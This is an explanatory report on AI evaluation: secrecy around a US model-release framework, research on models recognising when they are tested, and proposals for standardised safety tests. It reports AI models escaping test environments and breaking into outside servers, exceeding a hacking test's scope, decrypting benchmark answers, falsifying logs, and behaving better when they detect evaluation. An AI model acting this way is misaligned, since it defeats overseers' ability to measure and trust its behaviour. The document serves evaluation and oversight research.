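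Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages that month. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described them as revealing the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request.

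On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

| Records | Pages | Stated grounds |
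|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged deliberation or advice |
| A draft executive order | 7 | Privileged deliberation or advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

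Some of this is plausible, since a list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest anyone who wanted to steal the model. The national security claim is harder to assess for the framework itself, because that exemption covers only properly classified information, and the official called the framework unclassified in August. The government may have classified all or part of it since, or a court may find that the exemption does not apply.

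Contamination cannot justify the refusal, at least on the public evidence. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and a seven-page document about procedure is unlikely to contain test questions. The strongest argument for secrecy applies to the questions themselves. It might extend to the exact threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it, but it does not obviously extend to who runs the test, what kinds of danger the test covers or how a company can dispute the result.

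According to the Protect Democracy complaint, when those rules are also secret, Congress cannot oversee them and companies left out cannot know why. The complaint also cites a July incident in which OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI and two outside groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but independent evaluators still cannot tell whether the government's review tests for that failure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

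Secrecy also prevents comparison between laboratories. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, institutes abroad could not test the same model before release, and nobody could measure how far their results differed from the American ones.

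### Checking a sealed test

The holder of a secret test can make it partly checkable. Before first using it, the holder could publish a hash of the file containing the questions and scoring rules. An auditor, a court or a second institute that later got the file could then confirm that nobody had changed it after seeing the results. The holder could also publish retired questions so that outsiders could count the faulty ones. Outside specialists could review a random sample of the questions still in use.

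Two institutes could write separate sets of questions to the same public specification and run the same frozen model on both sets. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, at least one set would not match the specification. The institutes could learn this without showing their questions to the public or to each other. As with the national kilograms, matching scores would not rule out a mistake that both institutes had made, such as copying a wrong answer from the same textbook.

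The holder of a secret test on nerve agents can never safely publish its retired questions, so outside specialists with clearance would have to do most of the checking. The public would have to trust those specialists, but could still know their names, the method they checked and how many faults they found.

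## Experiments on AI models that recognise a test

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. A tablet dissolves at the same rate whether or not anyone records the result, but a language model's reply depends on all the text it receives, and a test often reads differently from an ordinary request. It may look like an exam or offer an unusually convenient chance to cheat. Training also rewards models for satisfying a grader, so a model may learn to respond differently to requests that look graded.

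Recognising a test is different from saying so or acting on it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". A model that recognises a test may say so, for example by writing in its reasoning that the scenario looks artificial, and it may also behave differently as a result of recognising the test. Only the change in behaviour makes a score misleading, but recognition and remarks about it are easier to measure.

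### The Volkswagen precedent

In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Researchers working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They expected fairly clean results, but found Volkswagens emitting as much as 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its engines to run their full emissions controls only during testing.

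Repeating the official test in another laboratory would not have exposed the software, because any competent laboratory would have run the same cycle and got the same low figure. The fixed cycle let laboratories reproduce each other's results, but it also made the test easy for the software to recognise. The European Union kept a laboratory test and, in 2016, added on-road measurement to its requirements for approving new car models.

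A strict AI protocol has the same drawback, since every institute uses the same recognisable prompts. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Another difference is that AI models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use, while the cars polluted less in the laboratory than on the road.

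### Recognising a test and saying so

In 2025, Needham and colleagues had models classify transcripts as tests or real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied this kind of measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a separate copy of the model to classify each complete transcript. Monitoring models also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for reasoning about grading or oversight in general.

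| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

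The classifier relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was usually doing a school assignment or trying out the model. GPT-5.2 achieved its near-perfect figures when asked about finished transcripts, so they do not show that it distinguished tests from real use while doing the task.

A model can also recognise which test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified the web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

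Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test recognition in the internal activations of six open models. They recorded each model's activations for 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations as a probe, a direction along which they could score other prompts. Given one random prompt from a test and one that was not, the probe identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

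The models seldom mentioned the distinction. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe's score correlated only weakly with whether a prompt led to a remark, never above 0.19. The weak correlation may partly reflect a crude probe and the rarity of remarks, but it means that an institute cannot treat a model's silence as evidence that it has not recognised the test.

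Remarks about testing can become more common without anyone training for them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training that included no alignment tasks. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the finding to Neo Research and said it covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

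A fall in how often a model mentions grading or oversight is hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples after capabilities training and 2.7% of samples from the released model. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have behaved well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped mentioning something that still affected its choices. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these two explanations.

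### Raising and lowering recognition

If a model behaves better when its reasoning mentions a test, recognising the test may not be the cause, because an artificial scenario could produce both the mention and the better behaviour. To establish the cause, researchers have to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) collected correlational and causal evidence at OpenAI for *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was measuring, but this is only a correlation, and the test situations may have been harder.

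The researchers then changed what the models were told. Telling them plainly that the agent was under evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. These effects are causal and suggest that how a model interprets a test can matter more than whether it recognises one.

A smaller experiment on Anthropic's models seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task with a tempting shortcut and told them, in one added line of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which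 may explain part of the effect. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

The exact wording also matters in other ways. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when it recognises a test, without saying that it recognises one. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because someone can also evaluate a deployed model.

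Researchers can also change a model's activations directly instead of adding words. For its system card on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic recorded the difference between activations for prompts about testing and those for prompts about ordinary conversation, then suppressed that difference while the model worked. As a control, it did the same with irrelevant pairs, such as a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving.

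Anthropic tried four test-related directions in automated audits of the model's behaviour. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and flattery, and scores on biology questions did not change significantly.

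The rise in misbehaviour is causal evidence, but its meaning is uncertain. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than ordinary tests suggest. But Anthropic points out that the model may identify misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would show the same caution in real use. The near-zero results are also inconclusive, because in the blackmail test a tool for interpreting activations still found signs that the model recognised the test in a fairly high share of runs after the suppression.

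Results for other Claude models also suggest that recognising a test has a real but limited effect on behaviour. Hua summarises an earlier experiment in which suppressing this recognition sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give more misaligned responses. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports significantly more remarks about testing than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour.

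The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 look more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that test recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure comes from a judge model's interpretation of readings of Mythos 5.2's internal signals, not from an intervention. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

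### Close agreement on the wrong number

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of the requests it treats as tests and 10% of those it treats as real. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, much as GPT-5.2 did when asked. Its measured and actual rates of harm are

test: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.1%

real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%.

If ten institutes each ran 10,000 independent prompts, their results would have a standard uncertainty of about 0.1 points. They would agree closely on a figure almost nine times too low. Agreement does not establish construct validity, and the score would not even describe the model's ordinary behaviour. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model referred to testing so often.

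Institutes can also get different scores because a model recognises a test. If one institute's instructions included the word "benchmark" and another's did not, peralice's results suggest that their scores for Fable 5.2 could differ by 27 points. An institute using Fable 5.1 as its reference model would see a shift of only 4 points and might conclude that its set-up was sound. This is another failure of commutability, and it can occur even between successive versions of a model.

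### Equivalents of the road test

The simplest remedy is to make test tasks more realistic. Removing an exam format is easy, but tests of agents also need believable files, websites and tools. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in real use, and reports that improving its models on these tests led to safer behaviour in deployment.

Realistic tests can be dangerous when they give the model real tools. The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge with live internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

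Simulated tools are safer than real ones, but they have to be convincing. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the responses of coding tools, then asked another model to pick the real session from each pair. At first it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, but few outside institutes have such records.

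Sampling prompts from real conversations makes a test more like real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting transcripts as tests, about the same share as for transcripts of real use. The method also predicted changes in how often models produced disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the frequency changed by at least half between models, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with 7 for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

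The method was less successful at forecasting exact rates. Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live service.

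Rare failures are a harder problem. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of including even one. New abilities may also cause failures that old conversations would never prompt.

In-use testing is also less reproducible, just as road tests vary with traffic and weather. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may have contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that outside institutes generally cannot obtain the conversations, because they are private. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Institutes might accept that loss of accuracy to have a set of conversations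 they can all use.

An institute could report a model's score both normally and with test recognition suppressed by changing the model's activations. A large difference would be a warning that the normal score may not reflect how the model behaves outside tests. This check requires access to the weights, which outsiders rarely have for closed models. Institutes would also have to choose what to suppress, and two could easily disagree, since only one of Anthropic's four directions had a sizeable effect. In the purpose-built model, where researchers knew what recognition should do, changing the activations worked less well than changing the prompt.

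None of these methods would replace a standard test, just as road measurements did not replace the rollers. Institutes could keep a strict protocol for comparing their results and, where they can get the data, measure how far behaviour in the test differs from behaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track this difference directly. If OpenAI published the results, outside institutes would at least know how much to trust their own scores for its models.

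## Current AI evaluation standards compared with a pharmacopoeial monograph

Official guidance on AI evaluation grew quickly in 2026, but most of it is advice on how to design a test, whereas a monograph specifies the test. Researchers write most of the tests and publish them as benchmarks.

### What 210 safety benchmarks have in common

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 (38%) explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The other 131 may still have sensible definitions, but a user cannot trace them to anything outside the benchmark. Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) rely on single-turn interactions, in which the model gets one message and gives one reply, so they miss harm that develops over a long conversation.

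Most of the benchmarks (79%) mainly report the share of replies that pass or fail. This measure counts a vague idea for a scam and a complete set of forged bank emails as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. By contrast, the acetaminophen monograph sets separate limits for individual impurities, and these limits differ by up to a factor of 50.

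The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. They also gave every benchmark equal weight, so the percentages do not show what the most widely used tests are like. Some of the weaknesses they found make a test easier to reproduce. For example, ten institutes can run a fixed list of single messages identically much more easily than a long task with tools.

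The review also explains why one acceptance limit would not suit every kind of harm. It multiplies the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common that kind of request is in real use:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of test requests for sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations, these categories made up about 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The formula therefore gives 1.1 exposures per 100,000 requests for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. The review prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its figures. The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the exposures differ by a factor of about 800. The formula is crude because it ignores severity and assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts.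 Even so, a regulator who set a single refusal limit of 90% would ignore most of the difference in exposure.

### What the official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which practices were established and which were still emerging, a question that a pharmacopoeia would normally settle before publishing a method.

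The July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, including automated refusal tests, as well as uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. It also doesn't cover how to design new evaluations or interpret results. An institute could therefore follow every recommendation, find that a model broke into 63 of 100 practice machines, and have no guidance on whether that was too many.

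NIST has since begun to cover uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

In Europe, the main text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the network's document, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion, and external validity means that the result holds under real conditions. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act itself is binding,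 and the Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

| Part of a monograph | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Network's document | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance limits | No | No | No common limit |
| Reference object | No | No, but suggests published scores for comparison | No |
| Suitability check | Advice on debugging | Trial run on a few items | Not specified |
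| Revision procedure | Public comment, with updates as the field advances | Not specified | Review through the EU's AI Office |
| Legal force | No | No | Indirect, as an optional way to comply with the Act |

The uplift draft and AEF-1 also have no legal force. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, and it sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It resembles laboratory accreditation more than a monograph, because two evaluators could both meet its conditions and run completely different tests.

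The network suggests comparing a trial run with published scores, but these are a poor reference when they come from a different prompt or scaffold. The network also gives no figure for how large a difference should stop the evaluation, whereas USP gives laboratories both a reference tablet and an acceptable range for its results.

Some researchers want NIST to go further. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before they enter service, and suggests that similar thresholds could inform decisions about deploying AI. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, in which agents attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, but reliability (consistency, robustness and an agent's ability to predict its own failures) improved only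 slightly. An agent that always fails the same 30% of its tasks gets the same accuracy score as one that fails a different 30% each time, although a user could learn to avoid the first agent's failures. The researchers call their findings preliminary and used only a few benchmarks, so the results are better evidence for reporting repeated runs than for any particular threshold.

### A draft monograph for one safety test

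The following text, including all its numbers, is invented for illustration. It concerns requests for help with fraud, one of the harm categories on which Khan and Hadfield-Menell found existing benchmarks agreed comparatively well.

| Part | Illustrative text, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Scope | This test measures the percentage of replies in which a model gives usable help with fraud, on 500 private English prompts. It does not cover long conversations, agents or other harms. |
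| Model identity | For open weights, record the hash of the file and the serving software. For a closed model, record the version name, the host, the dates, and any filters and system prompt. |
| Protocol | Send each prompt alone, five times, at temperature 1, without tools. Allow 8,000 tokens per reply. |
| Suitability check | Run frozen reference models A and B in the same set-up. A must score between 16.0% and 20.0%, and B between 3.8% and 6.2%. If either falls outside its range, no result counts. |
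| Scoring | A frozen judge model applies the published rules. A warning at the start of a reply does not excuse harmful help after it. Two fraud specialists regrade 200 randomly chosen replies. |
| Uncertainty | State one margin for these 500 prompts and another for fraud requests in general. |
| Reporting | Publish the score, both margins, the reference models' scores, every failed attempt, and how often the specialists disagreed with the judge. Do not describe the score as a measure of safety. |
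| Expiry | A result lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the developer changes the model. This text lapses after 12 months unless its issuer renews it. |

The record-keeping follows the benchmark review, which recommends noting details such as weight checksums, quantisation, access dates and the exact version of the judge and its rules. The scoring rule about warnings closes the loophole that the institutes found in their multilingual exercise. The prompts are private to limit contamination.

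There are two reference models because a single one might not respond to the same faults as the model under test. Model A answers immediately, while model B reasons at length before answering. The draft leaves the acceptance limit to regulators, as USP did in its draft methods for biological medicines.

The ranges come from an imaginary collaborative study. Ten institutes ran the protocol on model A and got an average of 18.0%. The standard deviation was 0.8 points between institutes and 0.5 within one institute, so a single institute's result has a standard deviation of

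√(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.94 points.

The average of ten institutes is uncertain by 0.94 / √10, or 0.30 points, so the range extends 2 × √(0.94² + 0.30²), or 2.0 points, on either side of 18.0%. For model B, the average was 5.0% and the standard deviations were 0.5 and 0.3, so the range extends 1.2 points on either side.

About one competent institute in twenty would miss each range by chance, and nearly one in ten would miss at least one if the misses were independent. An institute that fails should have to look for a cause before it repeats the test. Otherwise it could rerun the reference models until it passed. Ten institutes give only a rough estimate of the spread between institutes, so the first version's ranges would be provisional.

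### A run that fails and then passes

A laboratory tests a new model that also reasons at length. In each attempt, it sends 500 prompts five times to each of three models, which requires 7,500 replies.

| Model | Required | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 16.0–20.0% | 17.6% | 18.3% |
| Reference B | 3.8–6.2% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| New model | No limit in this text | 2.4%, does not count | 6.8% |

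On the first attempt, model B's score is too low, so the laboratory has to discard the new model's 2.4%. It reads the transcripts and finds that many of model B's replies stop in the middle of the reasoning. Somebody had typed a limit of 800 tokens instead of 8,000. A reply that ends before the answer contains no usable help with fraud, so the error made both reasoning models look safer. Model A's answers are short, so its score hardly changed, and the laboratory would have published 2.4% if model A had been the only reference.

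With the limit corrected, both reference models score within their ranges, and the result of 6.8% counts. The laboratory takes the scatter from model B, whose score is closest, which assumes that the new model's results vary about as much. That scatter is √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58 points, so the margin for these 500 prompts is about 1.2 points. The choice of prompts adds a standard uncertainty of about 0.9 points to any claim about fraud requests in general. The margin for that claim is

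2 × √(0.58² + 0.9²) = 2.1 points.

If a regulator had set a limit of 5%, the faulty result would have passed. The valid result would fail on the named prompts, where the range is 5.6% to 8.0%, but the range for fraud requests in general is 4.7% to 8.9%, which includes the limit. The regulator therefore has to decide beforehand whether the limit applies to the named prompts or to fraud requests in general. In a piece that UK AISI summarises, the French institute INESIA similarly advises evaluators with few resources to establish first which decision the result will inform.

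The suitability check caught a typing error, but it would have missed a new model that recognised the prompts as a test, because both reference models might have scored normally.

### Who could issue and police such texts

To issue the draft, people would have to write it, certify the reference models, keep the prompts and check the laboratories. No single organisation does all of this in medicine, and the candidates for doing it in AI also have different strengths.

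National measurement institutes are well suited to certifying the reference models, since they already organise comparisons and calculate uncertainties. NIST's AITE programme shows that such an institute can also keep prompts private and score every model the same way. But several of NIST's recent drafts favour flexibility over fixed methods. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. A customised assessment may well be better for a hospital choosing a system for its own wards, but it will not help another hospital compare results unless both build the same assessment.

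NIST has also outlined a general standard on AI testing that does not prescribe test methods, because they are still changing. NIST will submit the resulting draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, which will decide what to do with it.

European standards bodies could give a text more legal weight through the process described in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026). The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard, national delegations draft it and vote on it, and independent consultants check that it matches the law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity. This means that authorities start by assuming the company has met the corresponding legal requirements, so it no longer has to defend its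 own method in detail.

Bisconti and Galisai think general AI standards should not contain acceptance limits, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and separate standards for each sector set the limits. Under this arrangement, a bank's regulator and a games company's regulator could use the same 500 prompts for the fraud test and accept different scores.

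Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed a dedicated EU taskforce to set standards for evaluating general-purpose models, arguing that the EU required such evaluations but no standards existed for them. A specialist group could probably revise a text faster than national delegations can, but it would lack their experience of writing standards that courts and companies accept.

None of these organisations would necessarily check who runs the tests. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee auditors, assign them to audits, and fund them from fees that companies opt in to paying. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that safety claims about AI now rely entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose.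 "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes such as the UK's also test models, but developers do usually choose their private assessors.

Neutral assignment would matter even if every auditor were honest, because it would prevent a developer from hiring several auditors and publishing only the lowest score. If five laboratories' results on the fraud test had a standard deviation of 0.58 points, a developer that published only the lowest of the five would report a rate about 0.7 points too low on average (1.16 × 0.58).

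The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards but would not write their methods, so another body would have to issue the monograph. The fee structure also has the same weakness as NIST's voluntary programme, because a company that expects a bad result does not have to opt in.

Any issuer could have trouble funding its work. Thousands of laboratories buy pharmaceutical reference standards, but the EU Code's safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, its drafters assumed in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. With so few customers, sales could not pay for collaborative studies and new reference models unless the price was very high, and an issuer that depended on a few developers for income would find it hard to be strict with them. Public funding seems more suitable, at least at first.

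### The case against standardising now

AI evaluation methods may be too new to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai, who favour standards, concede that standardisation normally assumes stable methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results, and that AI evaluation does not yet have them. At USP, the comment period and the usual delay before a new text becomes official together take about nine months, not counting the time experts need to draft and approve the text. The judge and reference models used in an AI evaluation could be out of date by then.

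An issuer could shorten the delay by putting the prompts, the judge and the reference models in an annex with a much faster revision procedure, closer to the one USP used for heparin. The definition of usable help with fraud, the form of the suitability check and the reporting rules might last for years without revision. Bisconti and Galisai similarly want standards to specify which changes to a system require a new assessment. A separate annex is a good solution for simple refusal tests but less convincing for agents, because changing the scaffold can change which of two models looks better, and nobody knows which scaffolds people will use next year.

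Developers can also game fixed tests. The benchmark review links reliance on fixed metrics to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. A legal presumption would strengthen the incentive to game the test, since a passing score would then be worth money. Even if the prompts were private, a developer could train a model to refuse only requests phrased like those in the test.

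Without a standard, however, developers can also game an evaluation by choosing the benchmark, prompt and judge that give the best result, and readers have no fixed procedure to compare it with. A monograph removes that choice but gives developers a known target to optimise for. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the issuer changes the prompts and whether anyone compares the scores with the model's behaviour in real use.

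The objection about elicitation is the most serious for tests of dangerous abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. Developers may have to adapt the tools, scaffold and computing time, or fine-tune the model. A protocol that fixed these choices in January could fall short of the state of the art by June, and a laboratory that followed it exactly would then underestimate what the model could do.

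Yet the same Code requires evaluations to be reproducible. Bisconti and Galisai suggest reconciling the two demands by defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties rather than identical output. A laboratory would take a baseline measurement with fixed settings and software versions, then vary the conditions and report how much the result changed. In a monograph for a hacking test, this baseline could serve as the standard score, reported alongside a best-effort score.

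The fraud test has the same limitation. It measures what someone gets by asking once, in plain words, so a low score does not show that a determined criminal would fail. The draft forbids laboratories from describing the score as a measure of safety, but buyers could still read it that way. The benchmark review warns that strong results can create a false sense of security. An official text would probably add to it, because people give more weight to a number with a government's name on it.

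Waiting also causes problems. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without standards, every company has to invent its own proof that it complies with the law, and every assessor has to judge unfamiliar evidence with little basis for comparing cases. They recommend staged release and monitoring where nobody yet knows the right limits. That would let an issuer publish methods first and set limits only after laboratories had shown that they could get the same result.
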